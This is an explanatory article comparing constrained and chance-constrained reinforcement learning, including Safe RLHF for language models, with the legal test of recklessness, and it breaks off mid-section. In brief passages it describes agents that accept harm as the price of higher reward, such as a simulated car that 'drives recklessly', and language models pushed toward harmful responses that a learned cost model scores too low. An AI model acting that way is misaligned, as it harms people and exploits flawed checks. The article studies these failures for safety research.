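# Chance-constrained and risk-constrained reinforcement learning compared with the legal test of recklessness

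## Background: decisions under risk and the legal definition of recklessness

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns, through trial and error, to maximize the total of a numerical signal called reward. Risk-constrained reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep some measure of harm below a stated number. In criminal law, a person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway without a good enough reason. Engineers and courts both have to judge actors who endanger others while pursuing a goal, but engineers write their standard as an inequality, while courts leave much of theirs to a jury.

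### Agents, policies and episodes

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began developing reinforcement learning as a general framework in the early 1980s, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) later gave them its Turing Award for this work. ACM (2025) listed uses including the Go program AlphaGo, robot hands and the training of ChatGPT in its award announcement. Barto and Sutton built on the Markov decision process, an existing mathematical model of an agent (the learner) making a series of decisions in a partly random world.

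The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains these processes with the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. A state is the robot's situation at a given moment, which in this example is whether its battery is high or low. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go home and recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. For example, a search on a low battery may leave the battery low or drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot. After each action the robot receives a numerical reward, with 1 for each can and −3 for a rescue.

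The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Barto and Sutton treat this as a requirement on the description of the state, which must include anything in the past that affects the future.

Later rewards may count for less than early ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

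$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

so that at $\gamma = 0.9$ a can that the robot picks up on the third step is worth 0.81 of a can on the first.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, possibly at random, from what it has observed. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ means the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For example, in the low-battery state, one of the robot's two states, the policy might be to recharge nine times in ten and otherwise search. Someone who knew all the transition probabilities and rewards could compute a good policy. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without knowing them and has to learn by acting, which causes much of the danger.

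An agent often observes only part of the state, for instance through a camera, so its policy must use the history of its observations. Ashton (2021) argues in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* that a law-abiding agent will probably need such a history even when it observes the full state, because so many laws concern sequences of acts.

An episode is one complete run from a starting state to the end of the task, such as a game of chess, a trip through a maze or a delivery.

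### Why harm gets its own number

The can-collecting robot receives a reward of −3 when it has to be rescued, on the same scale as its reward for collecting cans, and it has no separate record of harm. This follows what Barto and Sutton call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

Suppose a search on a low battery yields 4 cans on average if the battery lasts, the battery dies one time in ten, and waiting is worth 1. With a penalty of 3 for being stranded, searching is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3, looking one step ahead. The robot therefore searches, and about one such search in ten strands it. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the penalty above 26. If a search yielded 8 cans and waiting was still worth 1, the penalty would have to exceed 62, even though being stranded would be no worse than before.

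The problem becomes serious when the risk is hitting a pedestrian rather than ending up with a flat battery. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. OpenAI pointed out that if the trips pay well enough, the agent may do better to "drive recklessly" and accept the fines.

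*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, makes the fuller case for separating harm from reward. A designer knows roughly how much safety the task needs, but cannot convert that into the right penalty before training. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too large a one may yield an agent that learns nothing. Even a penalty that works out well in the end does not keep the agent safe while it is still learning. The paper therefore proposes two signals, a reward for doing the task and a cost for harm, with a ceiling on the cost. The designer sets the acceptable amount of harm, and the algorithm works out how to weigh harm against reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the simpler argument that most problems are easiest to state with several objectives, and gives the example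 of a government that has to slow a virus and keep the economy going.

Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a badly written one will produce a dangerous agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions can be wrong. But they conjecture that designers could learn a rule such as "do not strike a human" once and carry it from task to task, because it applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible for simple physical harms, but much less obviously true of harms that depend on context, which are the ones lawyers tend to argue about.

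Once cost has its own ledger, the agent adds it up over the episode:

$$C = c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots$$

This total is random. The starting state may vary, the policy may choose actions at random, and the world may respond differently to the same action, so the same policy can incur a cost of 0 in one episode and 100 in the next. Each policy therefore has a distribution of costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the remaining 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. A policy that incurred a cost of exactly 10 every time would have the same average, but few people would call the two equally safe.

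Tetteh and Fleming found something similar on a simulated navigation task with the same budget of 25. They tested policies trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard method. The average cost was 19 across all episodes, but 139 in the worst tenth.

A designer has to decide which feature of the distribution to limit, such as the average cost, the probability of a harmful event, or the average over the worst outcomes. These options have finer variations, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint. The choice also matters outside simulators. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies limits on the probability of harm to humanoid and flying robots.

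### The Model Penal Code definition

The best-known American definition of recklessness is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes issued in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly when he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that some element of the offence is present or will result from the conduct. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation, given what the actor was doing, why, and what the actor knew.

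The template has no force until a legislature enacts it, and legislatures change its wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/4-6* measures the deviation against the care a reasonable person would take. The Oregon text, in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025), explicitly requires the person to be aware of the risk and consciously disregard it.

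Recklessness is one of four mental states in the Code, along with purpose, knowledge and negligence. Suppose a roofer throws broken tiles into the street and one hits a passer-by. The roofer acted purposely if the aim was to hit someone, and knowingly if the street was so crowded that the roofer knew a hit was practically certain. A roofer who knew that people sometimes walked past, and threw the tiles anyway, may have been reckless. One who never thought about passers-by, but should have, was at most negligent. Where a statute does not specify the mental state for an element of a crime, the Code requires at least recklessness.

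The definition has four parts, and each of them sits differently with a learning machine.

Conscious disregard requires the roofer to have noticed the risk. It is hard to say what would count as noticing in a program. Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that an algorithm's forecasts can be inspected, unlike a defendant's thoughts. But many successful learning methods are "model-free", meaning the agent learns which actions are rewarded without explicitly predicting their consequences, so there may be no forecast to inspect. A risk limit helps a little, because somebody has to estimate how the cost is distributed to enforce it. There is then an estimate of the danger on file and a person who decided it was low enough. This doesn't settle whether that person's awareness is the kind that matters.

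The risk must also be substantial. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", and lawyers disagree about whether the word refers only to the probability of harm or also to its gravity.

A risk is unjustifiable if the actor's reasons do not excuse it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces an example from the drafters' 1955 notes. A surgeon performs an operation knowing that it will very probably kill the patient, but reasonably believes that the patient has no other, safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless, because the reasons for operating justify the risk, even though the probability of death is far above any tolerance that anyone would set for a delivery robot.

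Recklessness requires a gross deviation, which is more than ordinary carelessness. Many people take slightly larger risks than they should, and a criminal court is not meant to convict all of them. The drafters listed what to weigh (the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct, and the circumstances the actor knew of) but conceded that any statement of the final judgement would "beg the question". The jury must look at the conduct and decide whether to condemn it. Hawaii's commentators said more bluntly that it is impossible to specify precisely which risks count.

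### Can a numerical limit do the work of this test?

A constrained learning problem appears to have counterparts to much of the legal definition of recklessness. The limit on cost resembles the rule against substantial risks, and the reward resembles the purpose that might justify a risk. A designer could hope that an agent that maximises reward within a well-chosen limit will, more or less by construction, not behave recklessly.

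Algorithms are not legal persons and cannot commit crimes, as Ashton notes. The legal definition of recklessness still matters for them because their owners want them to avoid conduct that would be criminal in a human, and because a court may one day examine what the designers knew when they chose the risk threshold.

Australia's federal criminal code borrows the words "substantial" and "unjustifiable" from the American text. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness* reports that the committee that recommended the test said it implied no mathematical or statistical calculus. Ashton also objects to a single permitted level of risk, for two reasons. First, a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Second, risk accumulates when a machine repeats a task. If each run carries an independent 0.5% chance of an accident, the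 chance of at least one accident is about 39% over a hundred runs and above 99% over a thousand. Ashton concludes that it may in many ways be harder to keep an algorithm from being reckless than from intending harm, because the programmer has to supply a ranking of harms by severity and an outside standard of acceptable conduct, which may change.

These objections apply to one crude kind of limit, a flat probability that ignores severity and repetition. A designer can choose a better limit, though how much better depends on its details. A small example makes those details easier to compare.

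A delivery robot can take one of three routes. Each delivery is one episode with a single decision, so a policy is a choice of route or a lottery over routes. The robot earns the route's reward whether or not it causes harm. The cost of the episode is the size of the harm, in arbitrary units, or zero if there is none.

| Route | Reward | Probability of harm | Size of harm if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
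| S | 4 | 0% | none |
| M | 8 | 10% | 1 |
| R | 10 | 1% | 10 |

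## Limits on average harm: constrained Markov decision processes

The average is the easiest feature of the cost distribution to limit. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a cost function as well as a reward function, and it caps the expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular ways to write a safety constraint, and many well-known algorithms build on it.

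Formally, a CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. Each policy $\pi$ has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

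The problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. A designer who worries about several kinds of harm can give each one its own cost function and limit. The expectation averages over everything random in the episode, so the limit is ex ante, meaning it applies once, to the whole policy, before the agent has observed anything.

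Discounting gives later harm less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision after 100 steps counts for only 0.37 of a collision at the start, though it does just as much harm. Ray and colleagues avoided this problem in Safety Gym by adding up costs without a discount.

### Finding the best policy by linear programming

If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, a computer can find the best policy by solving a linear programme, a problem in which the quantity to maximise and the constrained quantities are weighted sums of the unknowns. Fast standard methods exist for such problems. The CMDP has to be reformulated first, because it isn't linear in the action probabilities. What the agent does in one state affects how often it reaches the others, so these probabilities multiply together.

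The trick is to change the unknowns. Instead of asking what the policy does in each state, ask how often the agent ends up in each state taking each action. This is the occupancy measure:

$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected total reward and cost, discounted in the same way, are the weighted sums $\sum \rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and $\sum \rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)$.

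Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because visits have to come from somewhere. For every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'), \qquad \rho \ge 0.$$

The left side is the number of visits to $s$, and the right side is the chance of starting in $s$ plus the discounted arrivals from all states. For the can-collecting robot, the number of visits to the low-battery state must equal the number of episodes that begin in that state plus the number of moves into it.

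These equations are linear too, and so is the limit $\sum \rho(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$. After solving for $\rho$, the designer reads off the policy by taking proportions within each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}$$

This policy depends only on the present state, yet it is as good as any policy with memory. A policy with memory also has an occupancy measure, and the formula turns that measure into a memoryless policy with the same averages. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* established the result for problems with a countably infinite set of states.

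Two policies with the same occupancy measure can have very different distributions of total cost, and the linear programme has no variable for that difference.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The delivery robot makes one decision per episode, so its occupancy measure is just the probability of each route, $x_S$, $x_M$ and $x_R$. Route M has an expected harm of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and route R has 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. With a limit of 0.05, the programme is

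$$\max\; 4x_S + 8x_M + 10x_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.1x_M + 0.1x_R \le 0.05, \quad x_S + x_M + x_R = 1,$$

with no probability below zero. The best policy takes R half the time and S half the time, for an average reward of 7. Without the coin toss the robot could only ever take S, for a reward of 4.

Even large problems need very little randomising. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with $K$ limits, some optimal policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. In a finite problem, this follows from the linear programme, which has one balance equation per state plus $K$ limits. A solvable programme of this kind has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Every state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero unknown, which leaves at most $K$ to spare. An agent with a million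 states and a single limit therefore has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

The policy may have to toss that coin every time it returns to the state, possibly for ever. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore describe a second kind of optimal policy, which stops randomising after some step and follows a fixed rule from then on. The usual objection to both kinds is that a coin toss lowers the average harm without making the trips on route R less dangerous.

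### The multiplier

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't write down the programme. The standard alternative is to fold the limit into the objective, using a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. The result is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The algorithm looks for the policy with the largest $L$ when $\lambda$ is set, for each policy, to make $L$ as small as possible. If a policy breaks the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound, so the algorithm won't choose that policy. If a policy stays within the limit, $L$ is smallest when $\lambda$ is zero (or $\lambda$ makes no difference), and $L$ then equals the reward.

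For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, so any standard algorithm can solve it. Wachi and colleagues say this close fit between cost and reward is one reason the CMDP is popular.

With the limit of 0.05, the delivery robot's routes are worth 4, 8 − 0.1λ and 10 − 0.1λ. R is the best choice when λ is below 60, S is the best when λ is above 60, and they tie at 60. The Lagrangian's value there is 4 + 60 × 0.05 = 7, the same as the linear programme's answer. Altman (1998) showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two approaches give the same value under suitable conditions. These usually include the existence of a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and the freedom to randomise, without which the robot would get 4 instead of 7.

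Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would earn the robot another 0.6 of reward, or 60 per unit of harm. The multiplier is therefore also the weight that the limit implicitly gives to harm, which designers who use a plain penalty have to guess.

### Learning the policy and the multiplier together

In the basic Lagrangian method, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs. The algorithm adjusts the policy slightly towards higher $r - \lambda c$. Then it adjusts the multiplier:

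$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ is a small step size. With a limit of 25, a batch average of 40 and $\eta = 0.01$, the multiplier rises by 0.15. It falls when the average is below 25.

The multiplier rises only after the harm has happened. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that only the final policy is guaranteed to meet the limit, not the policies used during training. Training also may not settle on one policy. The delivery robot should always take R when λ is slightly below 60 and always take S when it is slightly above, so training can swing between the two, and the right mixture appears only as an average over the swings. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained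 Reinforcement Learning*, damp the swings by subtracting a small multiple of $\lambda^2$ from the Lagrangian. They proved that the final policy then converges to the best feasible one, with a small bias and under some assumptions about the shape of the objective.

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay at least close to the limit. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), takes steps small enough that data from the old policy can predict the cost of the new one. The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, which is how much more total cost follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ than from the old policy's usual behaviour there. The reward advantage $A_r$ is the same thing for reward. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the next policy solves

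$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[A_r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \quad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \kappa.$$

The states in these averages are those the old policy visits, and the actions are the new policy's. $D$ measures how far the action probabilities have moved, and $\kappa$ caps the movement. A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so each round goes like this:

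1. Run the current policy and record the episodes.
2. Estimate how reward and cost respond to small changes in the network's parameters, and how far the policy is above or below the limit.
3. Treat those responses as straight lines and find the best small step with a predicted cost within the limit. This means solving for the multiplier afresh, whereas the Lagrangian method carries it over from the last round.
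4. If no small step would meet the limit, take one that does nothing but lower the cost.
5. Shorten the step until the cost estimated from the recorded episodes satisfies the constraint.

If the algorithm could solve its problem exactly, the new policy's cost would be at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in size, in any state. This is a real guarantee but a very loose one. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times $\varepsilon$. The case for CPO therefore rests mostly on experiments.

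The 2017 experiments used simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method behaved well until about the 350th round, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties did worse still on the same task. A weight of 1 produced a robot that had enormous costs, and a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward.

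### What Safety Gym found, and what came after

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested the same methods on Safety Gym and got nearly the opposite result. (Achiam co-wrote both papers.) The benchmark had 18 tasks with safety constraints, in which a rolling point, a car or a four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through a cluttered space whose layout changed every episode. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and the robot could do something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area, in an average of at most 25 of them.

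Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a multiplier, and also CPO. They expressed every score as a fraction of the score for unconstrained PPO. Excess cost is the average cost above 25 at the end of training, and the last column covers all of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost per step in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
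| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO broke the limit on nearly every task. On the four-legged robot, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did with no limit imposed. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. They also left out a learned predictor of danger that the 2017 experiments had mostly used as a safety margin, so the comparison with the 2017 results isn't exact.

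The multiplier methods mostly kept to the limit, but they earned much less reward. With the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned none, so the robot was safe but made no progress on its task.

Later work has tried to steady the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (*ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, 2026) treats training as a feedback loop, like a thermostat that regulates average cost instead of temperature. Its controller reduces the swings by estimating disturbances and compensating for them. The classic multiplier update is a special case of this method. Policies can also be diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that such policies, trained with a Lagrangian, earned competitive rewards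 on Safety Gym tasks with steadier and safer training than the alternatives. Other work, including *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), moves from one multiplier for the whole policy towards safety in each state.

The methods have become steadier since 2019, but much of the evidence still comes from simulators. The research on feedback control leaves real robots and safety-critical systems to future work.

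### Fine-tuning language models under a cost limit

Researchers also use CMDPs to make chatbots less harmful. The usual way to fine-tune a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, researchers train a reward model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so each episode has a single decision, as with the delivery robot.

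Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but less harmless than a refusal. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore had crowdworkers rank responses separately for each quality. They also marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime.

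The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. It assumes that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A cost model $C$ learned from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with the more harmful response getting the higher score. An extra term in its training loss used the safety labels to push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero.

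Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The ceiling was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They adjusted the multiplier during training, using a running average of the cost scores.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of responses from the original model, the small Alpaca-7B, to be harmful. After three rounds, the share was 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model far more helpful. The limit doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round also brought fresh data, and in the later rounds researchers attacked the model to find its weak spots. In a narrower comparison, the adjustable multiplier was replaced with each of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none of them matched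 the multiplier on helpfulness and harmlessness together.

Limiting the average instead of every response matters more here than it does for robots, because these costs can be negative. Nine bland responses with scores of −5 and one appalling response with a score of +20 average −2.5, which is below zero. When costs can't go below zero, an average of 25 guarantees that no more than a quarter of episodes cost 100 or over, but allowing negative scores removes even that weak guarantee.

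### Stronger limits for language models

Several later methods change the limit or how it is enforced. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward and cost as the model generates text.

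An average cost measured on a sample may be lower than the true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside before training. It trains on the rest under a pessimistic constraint that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then tests the trained model on the prompts it set aside, and returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on average cost is below the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". At a confidence level of 90%, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

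In 30 trials, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. But every candidate passed its safety test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting a bad model. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as before, and people who want harmful answers have a reason to rephrase their prompts.

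HC-RLHF drops the training term that set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. That leaves only the rankings, which depend on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the rankings equally well, so they give no reason to set the limit at zero.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) say that limiting the average cost gives no assurance about rare, severe harms. They instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, normally the model before this training. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. A designer can also give the upper quantiles more weight, which brings the method close to limiting the average of the worst outcomes.

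The paper's actual constraint is weaker than the ideal. It adds up the quantiles where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a set amount, but it doesn't subtract the quantiles where the new model is worse. A model could in principle pass by improving on ordinary prompts even if it deteriorated on the worst ones, and the paper acknowledges that the measure doesn't certify dominance. In its experiments, the method produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on an unfamiliar set of test prompts, with similar helpfulness.

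*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also concentrates on the worst share of responses, but it applies this to the reward that training maximises rather than to a separate limit on cost.

In all the versions with a cost limit, the limit applies to a learned score, not to harm itself. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of responses as safe or unsafe and ranked pairs correctly about 70% of the time. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only about 67% of the time. Training then pushes the language model towards responses with low scores, including harmful ones that the cost model has scored too low. A high-confidence guarantee about the average score can't correct these errors, because it is calculated from the same scores. The score also depends only on the text, so if a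 novelist and a thief ask the same question about picking locks and get the same answer, the score is the same, whatever either of them does next.

### Frequent small harms and rare grave ones

Even if harm is measured perfectly, a limit on average harm does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 0.1. Routes M and R both have an expected harm of 0.1, so both are allowed, and the robot takes R because its reward is 10 and M's is 8. Over a thousand deliveries, M would cause about 100 harms of size 1, while R would cause about 10 harms of size 10. If the small harm is a scratched car door and the large one is a broken leg, many people would prefer 100 scratched doors to 10 broken legs.

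A stricter limit doesn't make the robot switch to M, the route with the milder accidents. M and R cause the same average harm per trip and R always earns more reward, so the best policy never includes M, whatever the limit. The robot takes R on half its trips at a limit of 0.05 and on one trip in ten at 0.01, and takes S on the rest. A higher multiplier doesn't change this, because it penalises M and R equally.

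A defender of CMDPs could reply that the designer chose the wrong costs. If a broken leg is more than ten times as bad as a scratched door, its cost should be more than ten times as high. For example, squaring the harms leaves M's expected cost at 0.1 but raises R's to 1, so with a limit of 0.1 the robot now takes M. The reply is fair, but it requires the designer to rank harms by severity, which Ashton identified as one of the hard parts of keeping an algorithm from being reckless.

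It also works less well when an episode has many steps. The linear programme and the Lagrangian both require the total cost to be the sum of a separate cost for each step. If each scratch counts as a harm of 1, twenty scratches in one episode total 20 when the designer squares each harm before adding, but 400 when the designer adds first and then squares. Only the second figure reflects how bad the episode was as a whole, and it is not a sum over steps. A designer who cares about terrible episodes, and not only terrible steps, therefore needs to limit something other than the average.

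## Limits on the probability of harm: chance constraints

The most direct way to limit terrible episodes is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a harmful event to stay at or below a stated tolerance, $\delta$. Space missions already use such thresholds. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct their course by checking if the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives these figures as a reason to prefer chance constraints to penalties. A penalty for crashing makes a planner more cautious, but it does not explicitly bound the probability of a crash.

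Chance constraints come from the study of industrial planning. Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* for planning over time under uncertainty. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) let a plan break its constraints up to specified probabilities, and looked for conditions under which a planner could convert the problem into one without randomness. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) addressed limits on the joint probability of several random events, the kind of limit that matters when an episode has many steps.

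### Joint and separate constraints

A chance constraint on total cost has the form

$$\Pr_\pi(C > d) \le \delta.$$

Here $d$ is a ceiling on each episode's cost, whereas in a CMDP it was a ceiling on the average cost. With $d = 25$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the policy from Tetteh and Fleming's example violates the chance constraint because it has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, even though its average cost is 10. People in finance state the same condition as a limit on value-at-risk, the level that costs exceed with probability at most $\delta$.

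The harmful event can also be entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, the constraint is

$$\Pr_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

This is a special case of the limit on total cost, with a cost of 1 for every step in $U$ and a ceiling of zero.

Both of these are joint constraints, because one tolerance covers the whole episode. Separate constraints (also called stage-wise constraints) apply the tolerance to each step on its own, so that $\Pr_\pi(s_t \in U) \le \delta$ for every $t$. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of being in an unsafe state at each of an episode's 40 steps. Separate constraints depend only on these per-step probabilities, but the share of episodes that include an unsafe step also depends on how the risks at different steps are related. That share is about a third if the risks are independent, and only 1% if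 the same 1% of episodes are unsafe from beginning to end.

They are still popular because, in a task that never ends, the probability of staying safe forever is usually zero, so no policy could satisfy a joint constraint with a tolerance below 100% (Schmid and Fochesato, 2023, *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*).

### Why chance constraints are hard to enforce

Suppose a robot passes two gardens on its way to work. Cutting across either one ruins a flower bed, at a cost of 1, and the designer allows the total cost to exceed 1 in at most 5% of episodes. A robot that cuts across only the first garden, or only the second, never exceeds a cost of 1. A robot following the policy halfway between these two tosses a coin at each garden to decide whether to cut across. It crosses both gardens in 25% of episodes, well above the 5% allowed.

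A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members lies entirely within the set. The feasible policies in this example do not form a convex set. This makes the best policy harder to find, because most fast optimisation methods rely on convexity to ensure that a series of small improvements leads to the best answer.

The garden example also shows why the limit depends on the whole episode. Suppose a robot tosses a coin once, at the start of the day, to decide which garden to cross. On average, it crosses each garden as often as the robot that tosses a coin twice, but it never exceeds the ceiling. The linear programme for CMDPs can't distinguish the two policies because they have the same occupancy measure.

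Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe the same trouble in optimisation generally. The feasible set can be non-convex even when every function in the problem is linear. Checking even one candidate solution may require simulation, which takes a lot of computation when the tolerance is small. A single linear constraint with normally distributed coefficients is one exception, but Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a convex feasible set and an easily computed probability a "rare commodity".

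One general remedy is to draw many random scenarios and find a solution that satisfies the constraint in all of them. If the constraint is convex in each scenario, a known formula gives a sufficient number of scenarios. For 200 decision variables, a tolerance of 1% and 99% confidence, the formula gives 285,063 scenarios. A neural network has many more than 200 parameters, and its constraints are rarely convex.

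### Adding up the risk of each step

Most work on joint chance constraints, as Wachi and colleagues note, replaces the constraint with something easier. A popular replacement uses Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. For unsafe states,

$$\Pr_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr_\pi(s_t \in U) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

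The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting it to $\delta$ gives an ordinary CMDP with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, and any policy that satisfies this limit also satisfies the joint chance constraint.

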